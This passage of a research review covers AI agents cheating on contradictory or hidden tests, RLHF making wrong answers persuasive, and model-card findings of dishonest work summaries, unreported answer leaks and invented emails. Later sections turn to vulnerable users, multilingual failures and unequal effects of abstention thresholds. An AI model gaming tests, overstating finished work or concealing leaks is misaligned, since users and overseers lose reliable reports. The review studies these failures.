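In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for every task so that they conflicted with the written specification. They told models to follow the specification, so any program that passed the tests had to violate it. GPT-5, since superseded, passed 76% of the real software tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of shorter programming problems with one wrong value. The software tasks involved several files and gave models more tools, so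 their difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

The prompt's wording had a large effect on cheating. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. When they were told to stop and explain any faulty test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. GPT-5 could therefore recognise the conflict and respond properly, so its behaviour under the looser prompt comes close to meeting the Codex test for misalignment, although the stricter prompt also told it to look for faults.

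On the software tasks, the researchers also let models stop and ask for human help. This cut cheating on the contradictory version from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Letting models resubmit after a failed test slightly raised the average cheating rate across all models, from 33% to 38%. An agent that keeps receiving "test failed" and can only try again is in much the same position as the model in the grading example.

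### Long tasks and misleading test results

A user who commissions a large program may have no way to judge it except by running some tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading those tests can be, using 30 programming projects that ranged from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of each feature on its own but not the tests that combined features, although the specification required every combination to work. For a database, the visible tests might check searching and grouping separately, while a hidden test would check both in one query.

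Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with project size, measured by the length of a reference solution. At the 90th percentile, where only a tenth of runs did worse, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

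Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which goes too far. An agent that builds each feature without gaming the tests but can't make the features work together would produce the same gap. Models with higher general-knowledge scores also had smaller gaps, as one would expect if lack of ability caused much of the problem. Some cases are harder to excuse, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. In either case, a person who relies on the test results gets a program that looks finished but doesn't work.

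### Experiments on convincing but wrong answers

If graders reward what looks right, training might also make wrong answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then judged outputs from before and after preference-based training. They had up to three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

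Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often and the story answers 6.0 or 9.4 points more often, depending on the reward model. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1 points on story questions with one reward model and by 18.3 points on programs. After training, the question-answering model selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote less readable code, but with fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

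Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward correct answers only by chance. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

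They repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains the lack of learning, but the newer model or other adjustments must explain why accuracy no longer fell. They did not repeat the study with human judges.

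*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend their design. They argue that many developers cut long texts, and that withholding the story imitates human judges who have no time to check a long source. This fairly describes some real grading, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard training and didn't mention the missing text, so its numbers are not good estimates of what ordinary preference-based training does. The corrected run supports the narrower point that a model can learn to answer correctly when it and its grader both have the evidence.

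### Whether newer models have improved

Newer models have improved a great deal on the tests that developers publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, treats lack of diligence as a potential alignment failure. In one test, a model had to summarise a programming job from a record that showed clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features. The researchers chose records where an earlier model had misled the user. Previous Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives the rates from the card's chart as 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

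Mythos 5 also spotted every planted flaw in a set of data-analysis tasks, but it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to describe a flaw as a deliberate choice. In one case, a script counted people of unknown age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 fixed the calculation and explained the change, while Mythos 5 kept the zeros as a "convention" and mentioned that they lowered the average.

Anthropic calls these "toy" evaluations and says they are too short to predict behaviour well on long tasks, where such failures are most likely. It also reports a case from internal use in which Mythos 5 said it had tested work from start to finish when it had not. On computer tasks designed to be impossible, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist, Mythos 5 was slightly more likely than Opus 4.8 to work around the problem, for example by inventing the email.

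Another test put leaked answers within the model's reach and checked whether it reported them. Even when instructed to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to mention them in about 25% of episodes. Claude models nearly always admitted seeing a leak when asked in a follow-up message. This resembles Greenblatt's experience and suggests that the model often has the information it leaves out. The results cover only episodes where a leak had occurred, so they don't show whether a model would also admit to seeing a leak when there was none.

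Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In some cases where Mythos 5 stopped early, the descriptions mentioned fatigue or a shrinking text allowance, neither of which appeared in its reply. The tool can produce false descriptions, so this only hints at a concealed reason for stopping.

Progress since then has been uneven. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the best results so far on its automated behaviour tests. When Anthropic monitored internal use of the model, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, all aimed at completing the user's task. In September, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to lie.

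A fixed test can also exaggerate progress. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's later reasoning models cheated less on their benchmark, but couldn't rule out that these models now cheat on harder problems instead. Greenblatt raises the same objection to developers' figures, and notes that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. A fair comparison would test each model on tasks hard enough that all the models have the same success rate, such as 50%.

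### Selection, incoherence and commercial pressure

Expert users like Greenblatt choose tasks that push a model to its limits, so they see unfinished or oversold work more often than ordinary users do. The problem on hard tasks is still real, but an operator can't apply Greenblatt's rates to a service whose users mostly ask for short, familiar things.

A rival explanation is that agents may lose track of long jobs, since the bias-variance study found that models become less consistent as they reason for longer. This could account for much of the unfinished work, but if the mistakes in agents' reports on their work were also random, some agents should call finished work incomplete. Greenblatt almost never saw a model say that it might have done a poor job. A consistent lean towards claiming success is closer to bias than to variance, though it could arise because agents fail to notice gaps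 and habitually write cheerful summaries. Researchers could test this with the comparison of finished and unfinished jobs proposed earlier if they counted errors in both directions.

Developers also have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem, because programmers stop paying for agents that leave work half done. Greenblatt expects this pressure to lead developers to fix the failures that are easy to notice and measure, but is more doubtful about the rest. Customers can't complain about omissions they never discover, so those omissions create less pressure. The summary test fits Greenblatt's expectation about measurable failures, since its planted failures are easy to count.

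### Users who cannot check the work

Suppose someone asks an agent to prepare an appeal against a refused disability benefit. The agent finds the form and the deadline, obtains two of the three medical records the appeal needs, and reports that everything is ready to send. An adviser would notice the missing record, but the applicant may learn of it only when the appeal fails. The applicant is in the same position as a grader who misses omissions. The controlled evidence comes mostly from programming and games, so we don't know how often such cases occur.

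The easiest precaution is to ask the agent afterwards which parts of the request it did not complete or check. Greenblatt's examples and the leak test suggest that current models often answer this honestly. Asking won't reveal a gap the model hasn't detected. A user who trusts the first report also has no reason to ask, so a service could ask automatically and show the answer beside the result.

A second AI can review the work, but it can also be fooled. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading report. They did better when told what kind of cheating to look for, but the applicant lacks the expertise to tell them. Even with checks designed for the problem, Greenblatt estimates that one issue was about 80% resolved and a related one about 50%. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65%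 on more complex software tasks.

Companies may also be under less pressure to improve the work when users can't check it. If a company trains on customer ratings, an applicant who rates the appeal highly before learning that it was incomplete rewards the omission, just as the careless grader does. Companies could reduce this problem by collecting ratings after the outcome is known, or by having specialists check a sample of the work against the user's original request.

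## Whether difficult requests come more often from vulnerable people

The applicant with the incomplete disability appeal was an invented case. The composition effect harms real people in that position only if hard problems are more common among those least able to cope with a bad answer, and if those people take the problems to an AI system. Medical records and large surveys provide good evidence on the first condition, but there is much less evidence on the second.

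### Illness and deprivation

Which painkiller to take for arthritis is a fairly simple question. It gets harder if the person also has kidney disease, because common anti-inflammatory drugs can damage the kidneys further. It gets harder again if they take certain antidepressants, which raise the risk of bleeding when combined with anti-inflammatories. Doctors call having two or more long-term conditions multimorbidity.

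*Epidemiology of multimorbidity and implications for health care, research, and medical education* (2012) covers 40 conditions among 1,751,841 people registered with 314 Scottish medical practices. Of these people, 23.2% had multimorbidity, meaning at least two of the conditions, and slightly more than half of that group were under 65. Compared with people in the most affluent areas, those in the most deprived areas developed multimorbidity 10 to 15 years earlier and were nearly twice as likely to have both a physical and a mental disorder.

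English records show a similar pattern, but the size of the gap depends on whether researchers compare people of the same age. In *Age, sex, and socioeconomic differences in multimorbidity measured in four ways*, MacRae, Mercer and colleagues (2023) checked the records of 1,168,620 people for 80 conditions. In the most deprived tenth of areas, 41.3% had two or more conditions (multimorbidity), compared with 37.0% in the least deprived tenth. This gap is small because people in deprived areas tend to be younger. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of multimorbidity were 1.93 times as high in the most deprived areas as in the least deprived. The contrast was greatest for having both mental and physical illness, which affected 34.3% of people aged 45 to 49 in the most deprived areas and 31.1% of people aged 85 to 89 in the least deprived.

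A chatbot company whose users matched the whole population would see something like the small raw gap. If its users were mostly middle-aged, it would see a larger gap, because the difference between rich and poor areas is widest in middle age.

More deprived people also accumulate illnesses faster. Tran, Lip and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the accumulation of diseases and medications among older adults*, followed 414,746 people in the Glasgow area aged 51 or over in 2012. Among those with one condition in 2016, people in the least deprived tenth were 38% less likely to have five or more by 2021 than people in the most deprived tenth. Prigge, Fleetwood and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly measuring multimorbidity using disparate linked datasets*, studied 172,563 volunteers in the UK Biobank research project and found more multimorbidity in the most deprived areas at every age.

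*Effect of timeframes to define long term conditions and sociodemographic factors* reports the opposite in its raw figures, with the most multimorbidity in the least deprived areas. It covers 9.7 million adults and a much longer list of 212 conditions. The table compares the raw percentages from all five studies.

| Population | What researchers counted | Most deprived areas | Least deprived areas |
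|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 2007 | A physical and a mental disorder | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| England, 2015 | A physical and a mental condition | 23.3% | 15.4% |
| England, 2015 | Two or more of 80 conditions | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Glasgow area, 2021, older adults | Five or more conditions | 26.0% | 13.8% |
| UK Biobank volunteers, 2006–2010 | Two or more of 80 conditions | 70.7% | 60.5% |
| General practice records, 2020 | Two or more of 212 conditions | 74.7% | 77.6% |

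Age probably explains part of the reversal in the last row. A longer list may also include more minor conditions, which doctors may record more often for patients they see more often. Age made a large difference in *Socioeconomic inequalities in disease prevalence by age and sex*, which examined 17 common conditions among 2.2 million adults. In the raw figures, ten conditions were more common in the most deprived fifth of the population and five were less common. After adjustment for age and sex, 16 were more common there.

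In the UK Biobank study, the share of people recorded as having two or more conditions also depended on the records used, ranging from 12.0% to 50.9% across single sources. Hospital records contained the fewest cases, and a disproportionate share of those came from deprived areas.

At a given age, people in poorer areas are more likely to have several illnesses, and the gap is clearest when one of them is a mental illness. But these studies measure deprivation by area, and some people in poor areas are well off. They also count diagnoses rather than questions, and someone with five conditions may still ask an easy question, such as when the pharmacy opens.

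### Legal and benefits problems

Legal problems also cluster. The Ministry of Justice's *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023 Supplementary Findings Volume* reports on a survey of 10,323 adults in England and Wales about problems they had in the previous 18 months. The survey counted everyday problems with matters such as debts, faulty goods, rented homes and benefits, whether or not the person thought of them as legal. Half of the adults had at least one problem, and 52% of those had problems in more than one category.

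| Group | Had a legal problem in 18 months |
|---|---|
| All adults | 50% |
| Single parents | 78% |
| People on means-tested benefits | 73% |
| People who do not speak English well | 67% |
| Renters | 67% |
| Household income under £14,000 | 59% |
| Household income above £60,000 | 51% |
| Degree or A-level qualifications | 53% |
| GCSEs, a trade apprenticeship or less | 41% to 44% |

Some forms of disadvantage are clearly associated with more legal problems, but income makes only a modest difference, and people with more education report more problems than people with less. Age explains some of the education difference, since older people have fewer qualifications and fewer legal problems. Better-educated people may also be quicker to recognise that they have a problem.

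The groups most prone to certain clusters of problems differed from the groups most likely to have any problem. Most people with problems in several categories (57%) thought the problems were unrelated, while 35% said at least some had the same underlying cause. That 35% works out to about 9% of all adults over 18 months.

Linked problems are the most likely to produce a hard request. Someone can ask separately about a faulty washing machine and a noisy neighbour, but a person whose relationship has just ended may have to work out who keeps the tenancy before knowing which benefits to claim. A chatbot that treats these as separate questions could get both wrong. In the survey, relationship breakdown was among the problems most likely to occur alongside others. Among people who had been through one and had problems in several categories, half said that at least some of their problems were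 linked.

The connection with disadvantage looks stronger in the Australian state of Victoria. Victoria Law Foundation's *Justice at a disadvantage* draws on face-to-face interviews with a random sample of 6,008 adults. It uses eight indicators of disadvantage, including low income, single parenthood, long-term illness and poor English. A legal problem was reported by 38% of people with none of these indicators and 66% of those with five or more. Problems with government payments, debt, family and injury were four to seven times as common among highly disadvantaged people.

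The 12% of Victorians with at least three indicators had 25% of all the legal problems, about 2.4 times as many per person as everyone else. Some of the indicators, such as mental distress and being unable to afford heating, could also result from a legal problem, which may explain part of the association.

The Victorian data more firmly support the idea that a bad answer harms these people more. Highly disadvantaged people were far more likely to suffer each consequence the survey measured, including ill health, job loss and unstable housing. After three years, 43% of their problems were still unresolved.

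Claiming benefits adds another kind of difficulty, because people have to find out what they can claim, fill in forms, collect proof and meet deadlines, often while ill or short of money. Researchers call this work administrative burden. In the Ministry of Justice survey, 36% of unemployed people had an administrative problem, a category that includes benefits, compared with 21% of employed people. This gives some idea of who faces the burden, but the survey does not measure how much work a claim involves. It also does not show whether disabled applicants' claims are harder to get right than other people's, although they plausibly are, because disability claims depend on medical evidence.

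### Who takes these problems to a chatbot

A group's share of requests depends on how often its members take their problems to a chatbot, as well as on how many problems they have. Suppose that all Victorians were equally likely to take a legal problem to a chatbot. The 12% with at least three indicators of disadvantage would then send 25% of the legal questions. If they were half as likely as other Victorians to take a problem to a chatbot, their share would fall to 14%, close to their share of the population. If they were less than about 41% as likely, they would send fewer legal questions per person than everyone else.

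None of these surveys or record studies reports how chatbot use for health, legal or benefits questions varies with income, education or health. Vulnerable people could be more or less likely than others to use chatbots for these questions. People who can't afford a lawyer have more reason to ask a chatbot, but some lack a reliable internet connection or find it hard to describe a problem in writing.

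The best evidence on what people ask comes from conversations that don't identify the users. Mohseni and Spanakis (2026), in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, studied 2,122 English-language conversations from WildChat, the same collection that Potts and Sudhof used. One language model selected conversations that seemed to involve the law and an equal number that didn't. A second model then reviewed them all and labelled 1,367 as having legal content.

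In 52.1% of these, the user mainly wanted to know their rights or options in their own situation, such as whether a landlord could evict them. In another 21.4%, the user mainly wanted an explanation of the law, in 13.2% instructions for carrying out a procedure, and in 10.0% a drafted document. Of the 972 conversations in which the user sought practical or personal guidance, 25.3% involved more than one area of law. In 31.4%, the user asked for guidance only after the first message, so a system that assessed the request from that message alone would have had less information.

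Because the sample contains far more legal conversations than WildChat as a whole, it can't show how common such requests are. People checked 200 of the conversations to see whether they sought guidance and whether their main topic was labeled correctly, but nobody checked the labels for secondary topics or types of request. The 52.1% and 25.3% therefore rest on one model's labels. Mohseni and Spanakis also didn't assess the chatbots' answers, so it isn't known whether questions that crossed several areas of law got worse answers.

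The topics suggest a mixed group of users. Immigration was the most common main topic of the requests for guidance, at 14.1%. Intellectual property and business law together made up 22.3%, compared with 15.8% for housing and government and administrative matters combined. Anyone could ask about a trademark, but someone facing eviction is less likely to.

Such a sample may miss some people with legal problems. In the English and Welsh survey, only 11% of people initially saw their problem as legal, according to Legal Futures' *Only 5% of people with legal problems seek advice from solicitor*. Someone who writes that their landlord keeps coming in without knocking has described a legal problem, but a model that screens for legal content could overlook it. The chatbot could also overlook it and offer advice on getting along with the landlord without mentioning the tenant's rights.

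### Ordinary for the person, unusual for the model

A trader in Kano might ask in Hausa how to register a small business. Local officials answer that question every day, but it is an atypical input for a model trained mostly on English text. This kind of difficulty doesn't depend on how complicated someone's life is, and the person asking may not know that the request is unusual.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on language, though it tests safety instead of ordinary help. The researchers gave 16 models requests for harmful content, which the models should have refused, in English and six African languages (Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá). Another model sorted the replies into refusals, harmful answers and deflections, which were off-target and neither refused nor helped, usually because the tested model seemed not to have understood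 the request.

The main change from English to the African languages was that the average deflection rate rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, with increases for 15 of the 16 models. Refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%, while harmful answers rose only slightly, from 15.8% to 17.2%. Counting only harmful answers would have made the models look almost as reliable in the African languages as in English.

Newer models within a family often deflected fewer requests. In the African languages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 deflected 44.1% of the requests, GPT-4o 15.8% and GPT-5.2 7.6%. But some recent models still had high rates, including Claude Sonnet 5 (25.8%, compared with 7.3% in English) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (44.0%, compared with 21.9% in English).

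The exact rates are uncertain because the model that sorted the replies also had trouble with the languages. In a sample of 1,500 replies, it agreed with the majority of three native speakers 79.8% of the time for Swahili and 57.0% for Amharic. Models split Amharic's script into many small pieces, which Akinode and colleagues suspect makes the language harder for them to understand. The results can't be applied directly to harmless requests, such as a question about registering a business, because a model may respond differently to harmful ones. But a model that misunderstands a harmful request in Hausa could easily misunderstand a harmless one too.

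Language can cause a different problem when a model interprets the words correctly but misjudges where the user lives. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts that named no country, on matters such as taxes, pensions and unemployment insurance. They used each prompt in English and Chinese under three sets of instructions, which produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer assumed.

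Without added instructions, the models applied China's rules to 51% of the Chinese prompts and US rules to 24% of the English ones. Most of the other answers were general or compared several countries. When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, the figures rose to 53.3% for the Chinese prompts and 74.5% for the English ones. All seven models, from both American and Chinese companies, showed the same tendency.

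A Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance could therefore get a fluent explanation of China's system. The names of offices might reveal the mistake, but a newcomer who doesn't yet know the German system is less likely to notice. Chinese was also the more dangerous of the two languages when the models had no added instructions, because their answers in Chinese more often assumed a single country.

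The prompts were brief noun phrases, whereas a real person would often mention something that revealed their location. Wang and Suresh tested only two languages and didn't measure what users did with the answers. They also can't separate the effect of the language from differences in translation or from hidden instructions that some companies add. As a simple remedy, they propose that when an answer depends on the country and the user hasn't given one, the system should ask or state which country it has assumed.

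The people most exposed to this mistake may also be more likely to need help. In a survey in England and Wales, 67% of people who don't speak English well had a legal problem, compared with 50% of people overall, and 12% had a family legal problem. If they write to a chatbot in their first language, they have more legal problems and also give it less familiar input. The survey doesn't show how many of them use chatbots, or in which language.

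Speaking a language with little training text doesn't by itself make someone vulnerable, and English speakers have the same problem when an AI system applies another jurisdiction's rules. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report of Canadians who got AI-generated tax advice based on US rules but had accountants who corrected it.

### The same advice for different people

Even a plain question in a familiar language can need a different answer depending on who is asking. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot recommends a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

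To measure this effect, the researchers wrote questions about health and money based on real Reddit posts, leaving out personal details. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. Health care and finance professionals then invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several risks at once, such as low income, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for each invented user.

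| What the scoring model knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| User with low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| User with medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| User with high vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The figures are averages over the three models. A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The score for the same advice dropped by about two points when the scoring model was told that the user was highly vulnerable. For users with low vulnerability, the generic score slightly understated how safe the advice was.

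In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether users would get safer answers by saying more about themselves, adding one, three or five personal facts to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the scores with and without the full profile. Choosing the wrong facts to share didn't seem to be the main problem. When 100 regular chatbot users ranked what they would disclose on each topic, their top five facts matched an average of 4.5 of the professionals' top five on health topics and 3.75 on financial topics. However, people may not actually disclose what they say they would.

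Human experts did not check o3's scores, and Kempermann and colleagues call the study exploratory. The scoring method also accounts for how severe the harm would be, so some of the drop would be expected for anyone with less money or worse health. A further check would give o3 a vulnerability unrelated to the question, such as debt in a question about sleep. If the score fell just as far, the drop would come from the mention of hardship rather than a flaw in the advice.

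The model gave the runner and the teenager identical advice and, unlike in the biography study, the fault was in treating them the same. An analyst who rated difficulty from the wording alone would rate their questions equally hard and wrongly attribute the teenager's worse outcome to unequal treatment.

### Hard requests from other people

Many of the hardest requests come from people who aren't vulnerable. Greenblatt's failed software projects are far harder than most questions about a benefit claim. In the Ministry of Justice survey, people with higher incomes were more likely to have consumer problems and problems with a home they owned, and a boundary dispute can be as complicated as a rent dispute. The Victorian survey also found that one in four people with no disadvantage had an unmet legal need and low legal capability. Vulnerable people also ask about recipes and football, like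 everyone else. If most of their questions are simple, asking somewhat more hard ones than other people would raise their overall error rate only a little, although the consequences could still be serious.

A chatbot's value also depends on what the person would do without it. The Legal Services Board's *Two in three people have legal problems* reports that 38% of surveyed people with a legal issue in England and Wales got no legal help. For them, an imperfect answer may be better than none, and a chatbot could do more good than it would for someone who can call a lawyer. But access to a chatbot doesn't always help. In the Oxford trial, it didn't improve people's choice of medical care. Bad advice can also be worse than none if it persuades someone to miss a deadline. And many of the most disadvantaged people in Victoria did get help, since they relied more than others on legal and public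 services. If a chatbot replaced such a service, its advice would have to be compared with a trained adviser's.

None of these studies links a request's difficulty, the user's vulnerability and the answer's quality in the same real conversations. The surveys and medical records describe people and their problems but not what they asked a chatbot. Mohseni and Spanakis have real requests, but no information about the users and no scores for the answers. Kempermann and colleagues scored answers for people with different vulnerabilities, but the people were invented and the questions were not chosen to vary in difficulty. HoosierHelp measures difficulty and the quality of referrals, but its users are simulated.

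Some vulnerable groups therefore probably send more hard requests, particularly people with both mental and physical illness, single parents with linked legal problems and newcomers who write in their first language. How many more is unknown, and the difference could be small if those groups use chatbots less. Donated conversations could help to measure it, but people who volunteer their data may not resemble those who don't. Kempermann and colleagues suggest that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, could provide another source if its rules come to apply to chatbots. Researchers would still need a way to learn about users' circumstances without compromising their privacy.

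## Abstaining on uncertain inputs and its unequal effects

If some vulnerable groups send more hard requests, a company could try to protect them by having its system decline the requests it is most likely to get wrong. Abstaining this way usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but it can leave the worst-served group with both more refusals and less accurate answers.

### Predictions, confidence and thresholds

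In selective prediction, a system produces a confidence score for each answer and abstains when the score falls below a threshold set by its operator. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs.

Suppose a benefits chatbot would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. When it declines questions on which its confidence is below a threshold, it answers 70 and gets 63 of those right, so its coverage is 70% and its selective accuracy is 90%. It has avoided 13 wrong answers but withheld 17 right ones. Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives an accuracy-coverage curve. Accuracy rises as coverage falls if the chatbot tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A flat curve means that using the threshold is no better than declining questions at random.

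*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the standard rule for when to abstain to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 weighed the cost of an error against the cost of a refusal. In the simplest version, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs E and a refusal costs A. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × E on average, so the system should answer when

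p ≥ 1 − A/E

If a wrong answer about an appeal deadline does ten times as much harm as a refusal, the chatbot should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does only twice as much harm, 50% is enough.

Wrong answers and refusals can both do more harm to vulnerable users. The confidence threshold for answering should be higher for users who can't spot a wrong answer, because they lose more from it. Users with nobody else to ask lose more from a refusal, so they need a lower threshold unless a person or a stronger model takes over the request. A single threshold assumes that the relative harm of wrong answers and refusals is the same for everyone, and that a given confidence score indicates the same chance of being correct for every group.

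### When the average improves and one group gets worse

Suppose a system handles 900 cases from group A and 100 from group B, and gets 45 of A's and 40 of B's wrong. The operator then adds a threshold, and the system declines 100 of A's cases, including 35 it would have got wrong, and 40 of B's, including only 10 it would have got wrong.

| | Accuracy without abstention | Cases declined | Accuracy on the rest |
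|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95.0% | 11% | 98.8% |
| Group B | 60.0% | 40% | 50.0% |
| Everyone | 91.5% | 14% | 95.3% |

The operator sees total errors fall from 85 to 40 and overall accuracy rise by almost four percentage points. But the system abstains on four in ten of B's cases and gets half of the rest wrong, and B's share of all errors rises from 47% to 75%.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can happen with real data. The researchers chose five datasets on which models tend to learn a shortcut, a feature that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, a model meant to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays can learn to look for chest tubes, a common treatment. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness doctors may not yet have found.

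The shortcuts in the other datasets were the person's gender for classifying hair colour in photos (CelebA), the photo's background for telling land birds from water birds (Waterbirds), a mention of Christianity for detecting toxic online comments (CivilComments), and negation words for judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI). The researchers formed a group from each combination of correct label and shortcut feature, trained standard models, and raised the threshold step by step. They defined the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answered every input.

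Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the model abstained on more inputs. On CelebA, however, the worst group's accuracy fell, because the more confident the model was about a photo from that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On Waterbirds, CivilComments and the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI it rose throughout, but slowly. When the model abstained on half of all inputs, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% and the next group's from 77% to 95%, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

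To judge whether abstention treats groups evenly, Jones and colleagues built a comparison that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system but picks them at random, ignoring group. In the example above, this would give B an accuracy of about 74% instead of 50%. The comparison can't be deployed because it requires knowing which answers are right. It is still a modest standard, and the real systems fell well short of it on the worst groups.

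### Why confident errors survive

The explanation lies in how each group's right and wrong answers are spread across levels of confidence. For a question with two options, Jones and colleagues define confidence as

c = ½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. Confidence is 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 90% and 2.3 at 99%. The margin is c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong, so a confident error has a large negative margin. A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If R(τ) is the share of cases with a margin of at least τ, and W(τ) the share with a margin of −τ or lower, then

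selective accuracy = R(τ) / (R(τ) + W(τ))

Abstaining raises accuracy only if it removes a larger fraction of the errors than of the right answers. In the example, B lost half of its right answers but only a quarter of its errors, because most of those errors were made with high confidence. Shortcuts produce such errors. When a model has learned to rely on chest tubes to detect fluid, the lack of a tube makes it more confident that there is no fluid.

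Jones and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or higher, and falls steadily if it starts lower. The theorem applies when the margin distribution is symmetric and its cumulative distribution is log-concave below the mean, which means that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution curves downwards there. Bell curves and symmetric mixtures of two bell curves meet these conditions. The table shows this pattern for three bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 1.

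| Accuracy with no abstention | Coverage at the threshold | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

Group B started at 60% accuracy and still got worse, so its margins can't have this symmetric shape. A second theorem extends the result to some lopsided distributions. Skewing the distribution toward confident right answers preserves a rise in accuracy, and skewing it toward confident errors preserves a fall. Neither theorem covers a group that starts above 50% with a long tail of confident errors. The worst groups in Waterbirds and the X-rays fit that description, and their accuracy first rose and then fell.

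Even a group that gains from abstention will usually gain less than it would under the random comparison. Jones and colleagues derived what a worst group with accuracy above 50% needs to match that comparison. As the threshold first rises above zero, the system must decline the worst group's cases more often than other cases, by at least the ratio of their error rates. If the error rate is 5% for group A and 40% for group B, it must decline B's cases at least eight times as often as A's. A system that starts with very unequal accuracy therefore can't give B both equal coverage and the gain it would get under the random comparison.

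### Equalising accuracy before abstaining

This suggests closing the accuracy gap between groups before adding an abstention threshold. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, so a small group has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst off.

Jones and colleagues retrained their models this way. Accuracy without abstention became much more similar across groups. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as the models abstained more, at about the rate of the random comparison, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The theory didn't guarantee this, because groups with similar starting accuracies can still have different margins, but in these experiments the margins became more alike too. The method needs a group label for every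 training example, but not for the people who later use the system.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) shows that the problem depends on both the data and the confidence score. The paper tests three newer models that classify a picture by matching it to text descriptions. It mainly compares two scores: the strength of the best match and its lead over the second-best match.

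On Waterbirds, with a target coverage of 80%, using the lead gave the least-covered group 13 to 22 points less coverage than the average. For OpenAI's CLIP model, the worst group's error rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% under the random comparison. Using the strength of the best match cut the coverage gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a set of photos of objects in six settings, the worst group did not do clearly worse under either score than under the random comparison, but the strength score raised that group's error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

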